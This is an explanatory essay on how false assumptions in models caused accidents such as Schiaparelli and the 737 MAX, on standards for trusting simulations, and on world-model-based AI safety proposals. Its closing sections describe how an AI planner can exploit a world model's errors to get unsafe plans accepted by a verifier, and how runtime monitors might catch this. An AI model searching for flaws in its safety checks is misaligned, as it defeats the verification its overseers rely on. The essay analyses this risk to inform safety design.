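The European Space Agency's Schiaparelli lander reached Mars on 19 October 2016. When its parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound, the lander swung faster than its rotation sensor could measure, and the sensor raised a flag to mark its reading as saturated. Engineers had expected this flag to last 15 ms, but it lasted much longer. While it was set, the software calculated the lander's orientation as if it were turning steadily at the sensor's maximum rate. *ExoMars 2016*, the public report of the inquiry (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), puts the resulting error in the estimated orientation at about 165°, which is nearly upside down.

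The software calculated altitude by multiplying the radar's distance to the ground by the cosine of the lander's estimated tilt. The cosine of 165° is −0.97, so a radar distance of 4 km becomes an altitude of −3.9 km. Because the calculated altitude was below ground level, the software released the parachute early. It then fired the thrusters for 3 seconds instead of 30, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*. The lander fell from about 3.7 km and hit the ground at about 540 km/h.

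Nobody measured the 15 ms when accepting the sensor or tested how the sensor behaved at saturation after delivery. At 150° per second, 15 ms adds about 2° of error, while an error of 165° takes more than a second to build up. The team had not planned for saturation because its parachute model left out the rapid changes in canopy area that shake a lander at supersonic speeds. A few simulations before the flight still produced rotation rates above 150° per second, but the team did not examine the worst cases around them. After the crash, NASA ran a more detailed parachute model, and the rates exceeded the sensor's limit in many of the simulations.

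Before arrival, the team could verify landing performance only in the simulator. They ran it with many random combinations of parameters, but Tolker-Nielsen points out that such results are meaningless if one model, such as the parachute's, is not representative enough. Engineers could not have found the problem on the hardware test bench either, because its parachute model had the same omission and they could not feed simulated motion to the real sensor. As with Ariane 5, the closed-loop tests used a model in place of the inertial unit.

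The Japanese company ispace lost its first Hakuto-R lander at the Moon in April 2023 and published its findings that May in *ispace Announces Results of the "HAKUTO-R" Mission 1 Lunar Landing*. On the way to its landing site, the lander passed over a crater rim about 3 km high, and the measured altitude correctly jumped. Because the measurement now differed greatly from the lander's own altitude estimate, a software filter treated it as a sensor fault and ignored the sensor from then on. The estimate reached zero while the lander was still about 5 km above the surface. The lander continued to descend slowly until it ran out of fuel and fell.

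The company had changed the landing site after completing its critical design review in February 2021, and its simulations did not adequately represent the terrain along the new route. The filter relied on the assumption that only a broken sensor would disagree so strongly with the estimate. That assumption may have been reasonable over flatter ground, but simulating the approach over the real crater rim could have shown that it was false on the new route.

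In both landers, the software compared two sources of altitude information and correctly detected a disagreement, but the designers had chosen the wrong source to distrust. Schiaparelli's designers had considered only radar faults, so the software never treated the estimated orientation as a possible cause. After five seconds of disagreement, the software used the radar anyway, because the lander could not land without it. Runtime monitors have the same limitation, since a failed check does not show whether the sensor or the model is wrong.

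Tolker-Nielsen recommends simple plausibility checks, such as rejecting a negative altitude or a drop from 3.7 km to below ground within one second. These checks would have caught Schiaparelli's error. A general rule against sudden changes would not have prevented the Hakuto-R crash, because the sudden change there was real.

### Lufthansa flight 2904 at Warsaw

Ground spoilers and reverse thrust help an airliner stop on the runway but are dangerous in the air. The Airbus A320 therefore blocked them until its sensors indicated a landing. The official Polish accident report, transcribed by the University of Bielefeld (1996), gives the conditions. The spoilers could deploy only if there was either a load of at least 6,300 kg on each main landing-gear strut or a wheel speed above 72 knots (133 km/h) on both sides. Reverse thrust was available only when both struts were compressed.

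On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904 approached Warsaw in heavy rain. The crew flew about 20 knots faster than normal because other pilots had reported wind shear, and a tailwind further increased their speed over the ground. They also banked to the right to counter a crosswind. The right landing gear touched the runway 770 m from its start. The left gear registered contact nine seconds later, at 1,525 m, and the spoilers and reverse thrust activated only then. The wheel brakes, which had a separate activation condition, followed about four seconds later. The aircraft left the end of the 2,800 m runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died.

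Without the nine-second delay, the aircraft might have stopped on the runway. It slowed by an average of about 1.9 m/s² between the left gear's contact and the end of the runway. Had it slowed at that rate from first touchdown, it would have stopped in about 1,990 m, with 2,030 m of runway available.

The software correctly applied the braking conditions the designers had written down, but the designers had not stated their assumption that every real landing would meet those conditions almost at once. The crew could not override the block. Lufthansa's manual recommended the extra speed in wind shear, but its tables gave no way to calculate how much more runway the aircraft would then need. Simulated landings that combined high speed, a tailwind and a bank could have shown how long the logic might delay braking.

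The investigators named the crew's decisions as the cause, noting that the pilots could still have abandoned the landing. They mentioned the aircraft's design only as another influence on the crew's actions. Höhl and Ladkin later analysed the causal links in the investigators' report and, according to the University of Bielefeld, found fundamental factors that the report mentions but does not list as causes. The number of accidents "caused by" a false design assumption therefore depends on whose list of causes is used.

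### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up when the aircraft was flying at a high angle to the oncoming air. Boeing added a system called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to push the nose down when a sensor showed that this angle was too high. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors for this angle.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Ejere, killing all 157. The left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20° higher than the right one on the Lion Air flight and about 59° higher on the Ethiopian Airlines flight. In response, MCAS, an automatic flight control function, repeatedly pushed the nose down. The Lion Air aircraft had received a replacement sensor with an undetected 21° error the day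 before it crashed (Keneally, 2019, *Indonesian aviation authority releases report on the Lion Air crash*).

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), from the US accident investigation agency, the NTSB, reports that Boeing assumed pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement, counter it with the normal controls, immediately adjust the trim to relieve the force on the control column, and follow a memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. Guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed Boeing to make these assumptions. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* adds that the guidance called for a response within three seconds, and that the Lion Air pilots took longer.

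Based on these assumptions, Boeing classified the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". The classification determines how strict a system's safety requirements are, so a mistake in it carries over into the rest of the design.

Boeing tested the pilots' response in a simulator by moving the stabiliser directly, without simulating the sensor fault that might cause the movement. The test pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop. In the accidents, the same faulty sensor also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, along with alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. The Lion Air crew countered more than 20 nose-down commands in about six minutes before losing control. The Ethiopian crew apparently switched off the electric trim, but the aircraft remained nose-heavy. Flight data suggest the trim was on again about half a minute before impact, and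 another automatic nose-down command followed.

Simulating the faulty sensor itself would have given the test pilots all the warnings at once. Comparing the two sensors in flight could also have revealed that at least one was wrong.

### What the cases have in common

| Case | False assumption | Where it stood | Check that could have exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw, 1993 | A landing aircraft soon has its full weight on both main gears or both sets of wheels spinning | Implicit in written braking conditions | Simulated landings combining bank, tailwind and high speed |
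| Ariane 5, 1996 | The horizontal-velocity variable fits in 16 bits | Agreed by the partners, with no justification in the code | Running the inertial unit with Ariane 5's trajectory |
| Schiaparelli, 2016 | The saturation flag lasts 15 ms, and saturation will not occur | Believed but never measured; implicit in the parachute model | Testing the sensor beyond its limit; worst-case analysis |
| 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | Pilots promptly recognise and counter an MCAS fault | Written in Boeing's assessment and consistent with FAA guidance | Simulating the faulty sensor with all its alerts |
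| Hakuto-R, 2023 | A large altitude disagreement means a broken sensor | Implicit in a software filter | Simulating the terrain on the new route |

In four of the five cases, engineers had run simulations that left out what later mattered: the inertial unit's software, the parachute's oscillations, the pilots' other alerts or the crater rim. More runs of the same simulations would not have helped. Writing down an assumption was not enough either. Boeing's assumptions about pilots were explicit and in line with official guidance, but its tests left out conditions that could have contradicted them.

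### Bugs in systems with machine-checked proofs

The closest evidence about proved systems comes from distributed systems, programs that run on several computers and have to keep their data consistent. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) reviewed and tested three such systems with machine-checked proofs (IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar) and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results to users.

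None of the bugs was in the protocols that the proofs covered. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the proved part to the network, the disk and the operating system. One of these let a user hide an extra command inside an ordinary request, because the connecting code did not separate the parts of a message properly. Three bugs were in the specifications, which left out behaviour that users would expect. The other two were in the verification tools, which could report success after the proof checker had crashed.

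These results are good evidence that the proofs prevented errors in the parts of the systems they covered, since protocol errors are common in unverified systems of this kind. They also suggest that the interfaces between verified and unverified code are a useful place for engineers to look for bugs. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit to test those interfaces, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

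The three systems were research software with no sensors or motors. A formally verified robot controller has similar interfaces, such as the sensor and motor drivers that VeriPhy's proof assumes to be correct. It also has an interface with the physical world, which testers cannot inspect the way they inspect code.

### How often assumptions fail

Accident reports are good evidence of how an assumption can fail, because investigators can recover the hardware, read its memory and repeat the sequence of events. But they are poor evidence of how often this happens, because investigations normally start after a failure and so miss systems whose false assumptions never caused harm. Tolker-Nielsen writes that if Schiaparelli's flag had lasted 15 ms, the landing would probably have succeeded and nobody would have discovered the other weaknesses.

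The Lion Air aircraft had a near miss of this kind on the flight before the accident, when another crew met the same fault, switched off the electric trim and landed safely. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, records that a third pilot in the cockpit had warned the crew that the aircraft was diving. The captain's written report mentioned the disagreeing instruments but not the stall warning or the runaway trim, so the maintenance engineer had less information for finding the fault.

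The same report cites Boeing records of 27 stall-warning activations during or soon after take-off on 737s between 2001 and 2018. To estimate a failure rate from this count, an analyst would also need the number of flights and a rough estimate of how many events went unreported. For proved systems, even a count like this is missing, as Littlewood and Strigini complained.

The driverless-car company Waymo has published crash rates, but these can leave out failures that cause no collision. In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. In November 2026, several of its cars drove into a stretch of California freeway that was closed for construction, and one tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and no collision occurred. California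 barred its driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and the company paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, though city rides continued. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026) reports both the analysis and the incident.

The injury figure covers far more driving than any hardware study described so far and is strong evidence about typical trips. But the freeway incident would not have changed it, because nobody was injured. An average over all roads is also weak evidence about rare situations such as a closed freeway. If a particular kind of accident had never occurred in 270 million independent miles, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate would still be about one in 90 million miles.

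## Standards for accepting simulations as safety evidence

Waymo's crash figures come from cars already in service. Before a machine first flies or drives, an authority has no such record and must decide how far to trust simulations of it. Space agencies, medical regulators and vehicle authorities have written rules for that decision.

### Verification, validation and uncertainty

Control engineers use "verification" to mean proving that a controller is safe in a model, but rules about simulation use it to mean checking the model itself. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (NASA-STD-7009B, 2024) defines **verification** as finding out how well a model complies with its specifications, which includes checking that the program solves its equations accurately. **Validation** means finding out how accurately the model represents the real world for its intended use. **Uncertainty quantification**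 means estimating how far the results could be from the truth.

Suppose a program assumes a deceleration of 8 m/s² and predicts that a car will stop from 10 m/s in 6.25 m. Verification succeeds because the program calculates that distance correctly. Validation for icy roads fails because the real car needs 16.7 m there. On dry roads, if test stops show that the car brakes at between 6.9 and 7.5 m/s², uncertainty quantification gives a stopping distance of between 6.67 and 7.25 m.

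NASA distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is variation in the system, such as differences in grip between one stretch of road and the next. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge, such as not knowing how well the brakes work because nobody has measured them. More measurements can reduce only epistemic uncertainty.

### Influence and consequence

Authorities generally ask for more evidence when a decision depends more on the model and when a wrong decision would do more harm. NASA suggests rating each of these factors on five levels. The model's influence on the decision is "controlling" if engineers have no other information, and "negligible" if they have ample test data from the real system in its real environment.

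| Influence of the model | Negligible harm | Minor | Moderate | Significant | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling | Optional | Discretionary | Full | Full | Full |
| Significant | Optional | Discretionary | Discretionary | Full | Full |
| Moderate | Optional | Discretionary | Discretionary | Discretionary | Full |
| Minor | Optional | Optional | Optional | Discretionary | Discretionary |
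| Negligible | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional | Discretionary |

Cases marked "full" are clear candidates for meeting every requirement in the standard. In "discretionary" cases, project managers decide together with NASA's Technical Authority, which independently checks a project's engineering decisions.

A fatal crash counts as catastrophic, so the whole standard should apply if a simulation is the only evidence that the car will stop in time. Some test stops with the real car on the roads it will use would reduce the model's influence to minor, and the managers could then choose how much of the standard to apply.

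This rule is sensible, but it sets the highest standard for the models that are hardest to validate. Schiaparelli's team, for example, could test a complete landing only in simulation.

The engineering society ASME also scales the evidence to the risk of relying on the model in its standard for medical devices, *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018), known as V&V 40. According to NASA (2026), V&V 40 includes several concepts adapted from the NASA standard. *Preliminary Guidelines for the Rotorcraft Certification by Simulation Process* (2023) likewise makes a model's influence one of three things to judge before anyone uses flight simulation to certify a helicopter.

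### NASA's grades

Many of NASA's 43 requirements are for records. Engineers must record the model's intended use, its assumptions and their consequences, its known defects, and the range of inputs over which they have validated it. They also grade eleven factors, five about how they developed the model and six about how they used it. NASA illustrates the grades with a scale from 0 to 4, on which 0 means insufficient evidence. For validation, the other levels are:

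- **Level 1:** The model's concept suits the problem.
- **Level 2:** At least some important outputs agree with measurements from a representative system.
- **Level 3:** All important outputs agree with measurements from the real system in a representative environment.
- **Level 4:** All outputs agree with measurements from the real system in its operating environment, over its full range of operation.

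Engineers may also compare the model with a more detailed simulator, but only if that simulator meets the conditions for the same level. For example, the simple Turtlebot model could reach level 2 this way only if someone had first compared the detailed simulator with measurements from a similar robot.

NASA does not require any particular level. Each project sets its own thresholds and decides what counts as agreement, subject to the Technical Authority's approval. When engineers report results, they must include a numerical estimate of the uncertainty, a description of it in words, or a clear statement that they have neither. If they used the model outside its validated range, they must attach a warning that explains how far outside the range they went and how this could affect the results.

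In February 2026, NASA approved a new edition of the handbook accompanying the standard. The handbook includes guidance on AI models, advising engineers to explain where the training data came from and to test the model on separate validation data. It also notes that engineers may not be able to inspect the model or its training data in detail. This guidance would apply to a learned simulator that predicts how a spacecraft moves, but much less to a chatbot that helps an engineer write a report.

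### Medical devices

In draft guidance quoted in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (Lenz, 2022), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that companies often submitted simulations without clearly explaining why they were credible for their "context of use", the specific role a model plays in a decision. *Computational modeling and simulation* (Mezher, 2022) describes the draft's remedy as a nine-step framework based heavily on V&V 40.

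The final version, the FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), makes recommendations for physics-based and mechanistic models. It does not cover standalone machine-learning models (MedTech Intelligence, *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions*). A company with a learned simulator of the human body would therefore need other guidance.

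V&V 40 is still in its 2018 edition, but ASME (2026) has published a worked example. In it, engineers use a model to find which size of tibial tray, the part of an artificial knee that sits on the shin bone, is the worst case for fatigue testing. The model helps them choose what to test, but they still do the physical test.

### Automated driving

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers the approval of driving systems for fully automated vehicles. It sets out how to assess the credibility of a "virtual toolchain", the linked programs that a manufacturer uses to simulate the vehicle and its surroundings. Manufacturers must also report data from vehicles in use, which lets authorities check the simulations later. In March, the European Commission (2026) amended the annex containing these rules. The amendments include a provision on safety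 management systems.

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that in June a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. Meeting records in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) show that the rules rely less on strict pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management system, monitoring in service, and a safety case (a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough).

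The draft UN regulation on automated driving systems required a system to drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that no single performance figure defines this level. UNECE's *ADS* (2026) describes the global technical regulation, one of the two new UN texts, as requiring virtual, track and real-world tests, so simulation alone cannot support an approval under it.

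### Aircraft structures

In *Modelling & Simulation* (2020), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed a memorandum on simulating the structures of large aeroplanes. EASA's material for a 2026 conference on aeroelasticity, *Additional information and links*, says to consider how accurate or conservative the analysis is and how the structure compares with ones that engineers have already tested. If a test disagrees with the analysis, the engineers should find out why and act on what they find.

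A conservative model, such as one that always overestimates the load on a wing, can support a safe design even if its predictions are poor, much as an over-approximation can support a proof. But someone still has to show that the model errs on the safe side. *Reliability of Composite Analysis*, a conference abstract on EASA's programme page, says that makers of composite airframes still rely heavily on physical tests to validate their analysis.

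| Rules | What the developer documents | Who judges | Required number |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-STD-7009B | Intended use, assumptions, validated range, grades, and uncertainty or its absence | Project managers and the Technical Authority | None; each project sets thresholds |
| V&V 40 with FDA guidance | Why the model is credible for its context of use | FDA reviewers | No common error limit |
| EU automated driving | Safety concept, safety management and the toolchain's credibility | Type-approval authorities | No common error limit for toolchains |
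| UN automated driving | Safety case and the credibility of virtual tests | National authorities, under their own approval systems | No single performance figure |
| EASA structures | Accuracy or conservatism, comparison with tested structures, reasons for mismatches | EASA | None in the criteria above |

A single error limit for all systems would make little sense, because an error of 10 cm matters more to a parking system than to a motorway lane change. But without one, the result of an assessment depends on the limits each developer proposes and how well the assessors can challenge them.

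### The type 1 diabetes simulator

In January 2008, the FDA accepted a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova as a substitute for animal trials of artificial pancreas controllers. An artificial pancreas treats people with type 1 diabetes, who make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. It measures glucose under the skin, and its controller sets the dose from an insulin pump. Too much insulin can make a patient unconscious or kill them, so researchers used to test new controllers on animals before trying them on people.

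*In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Dalla Man and Cobelli, 2009) describes a system with 300 virtual patients (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children), a model of the errors of three commercial glucose sensors, and a model of how two commercial pumps deliver insulin. According to *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*, the developers drew each patient's parameters from distributions that describe real people with diabetes. This resembles domain randomization, except that the developers used the varied simulations to test controllers rather than train them.

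*Diabetes Technology* reports that simulating 24 hours of treatment takes under two seconds. A researcher can therefore test a controller on all 300 simulated patients for a day in about ten minutes, including with meals and doses that would be dangerous to test on a person.

Visentin writes in a doctoral thesis that the developers fitted the simulator's underlying model to data from 204 healthy volunteers, including estimates of how fast glucose entered and left the blood. Healthy volunteers make their own insulin, so these data alone could not show that the model worked for patients. Dalla Man and Cobelli report that the simulator adequately represented glucose swings after test meals in people with type 1 diabetes.

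That comparison supports a fairly narrow use. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* explains that the 2008 and 2013 versions left out how a patient's response to insulin changes during the day. These versions also left out the rise in glucose that many patients have around dawn. The same meal therefore produced the same glucose curve at breakfast and at dinner.

This omission could hide a dangerous dose. Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a patient's glucose by 2 mmol/L in the simulator, so the controller gives three units to bring it from 12 down to 6 mmol/L. If the real patient is more sensitive in the afternoon and each unit lowers glucose by 3 mmol/L, the same dose lowers it to 3 mmol/L, which is dangerously low. The 2017 version of the simulator added both daily effects. According to *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and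 Insulin Degludec*, this extended the simulator's valid range from single meals to several meals.

The FDA accepted the UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator, but not as a replacement for human trials. In *The FDA Accepted Uva/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, Cobelli (2022) shows the new route going from concept to simulation, then clinical trials, then product. *Diabetes Technology* warns that good results in the simulator do not guarantee good results in patients. It describes the simulator as a way to test extreme situations and the controller's stability, and to rule out poor designs.

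The FDA's decision was reasonable given the simulator's limited role. The simulator helped researchers decide whether to start trials in which clinicians could watch the patients and treat low glucose. It also replaced evidence from animals, which differ from human patients too. Neither reason would apply if a simulation were the last check before people used a controller unsupervised.

### What credibility grades leave out

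ESRD, which sells simulation software, criticises NASA's charts of grades as "ordinal assessments of process maturity". An ordinal scale ranks things without measuring the distance between them. A validation grade of 4 is better than a 2, but neither grade measures how many metres off a predicted stopping distance could be.

A model with a higher grade can have larger errors. A team that tests its model on the real car over its full range of operation, and accepts any prediction within 2 m, can earn a 4 for validation. Another team's model is accurate to 5 cm, but the team has tested it only on a similar car, so it earns at most a 2. If the real car has 1 m to spare, the first model's grade is no reason to expect the car to stop in time.

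NASA's minimum condition for agreement is also easier to meet when predictions are vague, because it requires only that the uncertainty ranges of the model and the measurements overlap. For example, a model might predict a stopping distance of 6.5 m when the measurements average 8 m. If both are uncertain by 0.5 m, the ranges do not overlap. If both are uncertain by 1 m, they do, although the difference is still 1.5 m. A project can set a stricter condition, and usually should for safety.

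Even the highest grade for uncertainty covers only the known sources of error, so none of the eleven grades provides the disturbance bound that a safety proof needs.

Defenders of these grades see them mainly as a means of communication. SmartSE's *Simulation Credibility Assessment* (2025), an industry white paper, calls its credibility level a qualitative link between simulation engineers and decision-makers. A manager who sees a 1 for validation can ask for a test before approving a design, without understanding the equations.

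The required records can also expose assumptions and limits of use. Under NASA's rule, simulations of ispace's new landing route would have needed a warning if the terrain was outside the validated range. These records help only if someone acts on the warning or tests the assumption. Boeing wrote down its assumptions about pilots, but that was not enough.

A high grade therefore cannot replace an error bound, although a low grade is a good reason to doubt one. Vehicle regulators are now discussing how to combine the two. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, reports that participants in a UN workshop on letting manufacturers replace some physical tests with virtual ones had not yet settled the credibility levels, the treatment of uncertainty or the safety margins. A margin could account for the simulator's error by requiring a simulated car to stop short of the obstacle by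 at least the error bound.

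## What AI safety proposals built on world models assume about transfer

The braking proof uses a model with two variables. Some AI safety researchers want similar proofs for AI systems that might run a power grid or design medicines. They propose checking each plan against a **world model**, a model of everything around the AI system that matters to the safety specification, and letting the system act only if the check succeeds. As with the car, the proof carries over to the real world only if the world behaves as the model allows, but a world model has to cover much more than the braking model does.

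### From the Open Agency Architecture to Guaranteed Safe AI

In December 2022, David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, published *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. In this design, AI systems help people build a formal model of the world from scientific data. Other AI systems then search for a plan, which might span decades, and a verified program checks the plan against the model.

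Dalrymple listed the hypotheses on which the design depends. The most important one for transfer is that a world model can be accurate enough for the plan's purpose and still be fully understood by a group of people. Dalrymple expected any false hypothesis to be discovered before deployment, making the attempt "a flop rather than a catastrophe". Past accidents give little reason to expect that a flawed model would be discovered that early. Schiaparelli's team, for example, learned that its parachute model was inadequate only after the lander crashed.

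*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a wider family of such designs, each with a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier that produces a proof or a probability bound. The paper ranks ways of obtaining the world model by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The last column applies the paper's levels to the braking car.

| Level | World model | For the car |
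|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are hidden in the training data | A controller trained on recorded drives |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A learned simulator that generates video of the road |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, checked against models that people wrote | Software that proposes braking equations and gives enough weight to the known ones |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Equations and a range for b that engineers have checked line by line |
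| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of the laws of physics | A proof that the equations allow everything the car's atoms could do |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | A controller that is safe on any road whatsoever |

Levels 1 to 3 differ mainly in how well people can inspect the model, and a model that is easy to inspect can still be inaccurate. Experts could audit a model with b = 8 m/s² and find no mistake in its equations, yet it would be wrong on ice. A black-box simulator trained on icy roads might predict the stop correctly. An audit does, however, give people a chance to notice that the model leaves out ice.

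### Sound abstractions of physics

Level 4 is the most ambitious way of connecting a model to the world. Let f be one step of the real system, g one step of the simplified model, and a the relation that links each real state to the simplified states that can represent it. The model is a **sound abstraction** if

f∘a ⪯ a∘g,

where each side is read from left to right. Taking a real step and then simplifying the result must never give an outcome that the model rules out when we simplify first and then take a model step.

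The car's real state includes the position and motion of every atom in the car and the road, while its simplified state is just d and v. After 0.1 s of full braking from 10 m/s on ice, the real car is moving at 9.7 m/s. A model with b = 8 allows only 9.2 m/s, so it is not sound. A model in which b can be anything from 3 to 8 allows both speeds. As with reachset conformance, a safety proof about a sound model carries over to the real system.

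The laws of physics allow icy roads, though, so a sound abstraction of those laws alone must cover every physically possible road, including one on which the car brakes at only 0.5 m/s². Excluding such roads requires measurements of the actual road. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the general problem in a footnote, where they point out that even a perfect model of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because that also depends on the state of human cells, which researchers must infer from data. A level 4 proof would therefore remove doubts about the equations but not about the measurements.

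Some AI safety proposals built on world models anticipate that the computation will be immense. They suggest building the model in layers, much as scientists describe a fluid in terms of molecules and molecules in terms of atoms, with a proof connecting each layer to the one below.

### The chance that the model is never wrong

For a model that may be wrong, Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula. Suppose a proof covers n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The plan then meets its specification in the real world with probability at least

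(1 − ε)^n.

With ε = 10⁻⁴ and n = 10,000, the guarantee is only 37%. A controller that issues 50 commands a second takes 10,000 steps in 200 seconds. Raising the guarantee to 99% would require an ε of about 10⁻⁶.

The real probability of safety can be much higher than 37%, because a model error does not always cause an accident. The formula counts every run with an error as a possible failure, since the proof no longer covers it.

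To give a 99% guarantee for a 20-year plan, the model could be wrong only about once in 2,000 years on average, however short its time steps are. Showing this by observation, at 95% confidence, would take about 6,000 years of experience without a model error. A carmaker could collect that much experience with a large fleet, but nobody can run thousands of copies of a national economy.

The formula holds even if errors at different steps are dependent, as long as ε limits the chance of an error at each step given that none has occurred so far. Suppose a brake hose is certain to burst during the 10,000 steps and is equally likely to do so at any of them. The chance of a burst at each step, judged in advance, is 10⁻⁴, but the chance of a run without a burst is zero. The formula does not apply with ε = 10⁻⁴ because a hose that survives until the last step is certain to burst then. When ε limits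 only the chances judged in advance, the correct lower bound is 1 − nε, which is zero here. The two formulas nearly agree when nε is small, and both give about 99% for ε = 10⁻⁶.

The limit on the model's error must also hold in the states that the verified plan visits. Suppose a model of a warehouse is wrong about one floor tile in 10,000, where oil has leaked. A robot that covers the floor evenly spends one step in 10,000 on that tile, so such test drives might suggest that ε is 10⁻⁴. But if the verified plan has the robot wait on that tile for 1,000 steps, the model is wrong at every step of the wait.

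Carrying out a plan can also change the world. For example, drivers may start cutting into the gaps that a cautious car leaves. Dalrymple and colleagues use a similar example to argue against relying on tests, but such changes would also make a world model fitted to the earlier traffic less accurate.

### Planners that search for the model's mistakes

Just as training can exploit a simulator's errors, a planner can exploit a world model's. Suppose the model's errors cause the verifier to accept one unsafe plan in every 10,000 plans. A plan chosen at random is unlikely to be one of these, but a planner that compares 100,000 plans will come across about ten, and it will probably choose one of them if ignoring a real danger makes a plan faster or cheaper. A commenter on Dalrymple's 2022 post warns that a system capable of finding a suitable plan is "putting adversarial pressure on your theorem".

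The 2022 design tries to prevent this by using a set of models instead of one and requiring the plan to be acceptable under every model in the set. For example, suppose the chance of ice on a route is between 1% and 10%, and a plan leads to a crash half the time on ice and never otherwise. The crash probability is then between 0.5% and 5%, and the verifier has to use 5%. The design treats ice as **Knightian uncertainty**, meaning that nobody knows its probability, while the chance of a crash on ice is known.

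If one model in the set describes the world correctly, every accepted plan meets the specification under that model, so the planner cannot gain by searching for errors, however many plans it tries. An average error rate does not give this protection. But if every model in the set leaves out ice, for example, the planner can still exploit the omission.

The set must therefore be wide enough to include the real world and narrow enough for some useful plan to pass. The same commenter writes that much of the design depends on this step, and suggests that a small example should be possible if the idea works. According to the commenter, Dalrymple agreed and intended to produce one.

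### Whether a world model makes the problem easier

Critics doubt that anyone can build adequate world models for the most serious dangers. For example, proving that a new virus is harmless seems to require a detailed model of the human body and measurements of its starting state, and researchers have neither. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained the software-testing library Hypothesis, argues that using a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro have proposed making DNA synthesis machines prove that their products are safe for humans, which Hatfield-Dodds criticizes in the talk as like asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Hatfield-Dodds would rather researchers ask directly what could go wrong and why.

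Moving a problem is worthwhile if the new problem is easier, and for DNA synthesis that depends on what has to be proved. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. An engineer could check each order against a list of forbidden sequences, without modelling the human body. The engineer would still have to show that the machine makes only what its software allows, and the proof would not cover dangerous sequences missing from the list. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest an AI system that estimates whether any given sequence is harmful, using a model of how molecular structure relates to disease. The objection that a proof only moves the problem is much stronger against this second proposal. It is stronger still against their most ambitious example, an AI system that plans interventions to stabilise the climate, because nobody can test those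 interventions at full scale beforehand.

Dalrymple and colleagues respond that the model should include its own uncertainty. For example, they would list a range of ways people might behave, rather than predict exactly what each person will do, and require the plan to be safe for all of them. This method is sound, but the result can be too cautious to be useful, as with the 695 m gap between two cars. If the model allowed people to do anything physically possible, there might be no useful plan that met the requirement.

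They also argue that an AI system can seriously threaten humanity only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that this ability would show that accurate world models are possible. The conclusion does not follow, because an AI system could carry out a harmful plan by watching what happens and correcting its mistakes, even if people still lacked a model good enough to prove any plan safe. A good driver can cross a city this way without being able to state limits on what every other driver might do.

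Proponents' most general reply is that every approach to AI safety assumes something about the world, and a world model at least makes the assumptions explicit. This is true and useful, because outsiders can challenge a written assumption and engineers can test it. But written assumptions can still be false, as Boeing's assumptions about pilots were.

**Checks during operation.** Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitoring the AI system for signs that the world model is wrong and switching to a trusted backup if any appear. They also suggest approving the system for a limited period and verifying it again before the next one. Shorter periods alone are not enough. With ε = 10⁻⁴, the guarantee is 99% for one period of 100 steps, but again 37% for 100 such periods in a row.

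The checks have to catch errors while a safe fallback is still available, so a monitor that detects the ice only during an emergency stop is too late. If the checks catch 99 out of every 100 model errors in time, the chance of a dangerous error falls to 10⁻⁶ per step, and the guarantee for 10,000 steps rises to 99%.

### ARIA's programme and its turn to software

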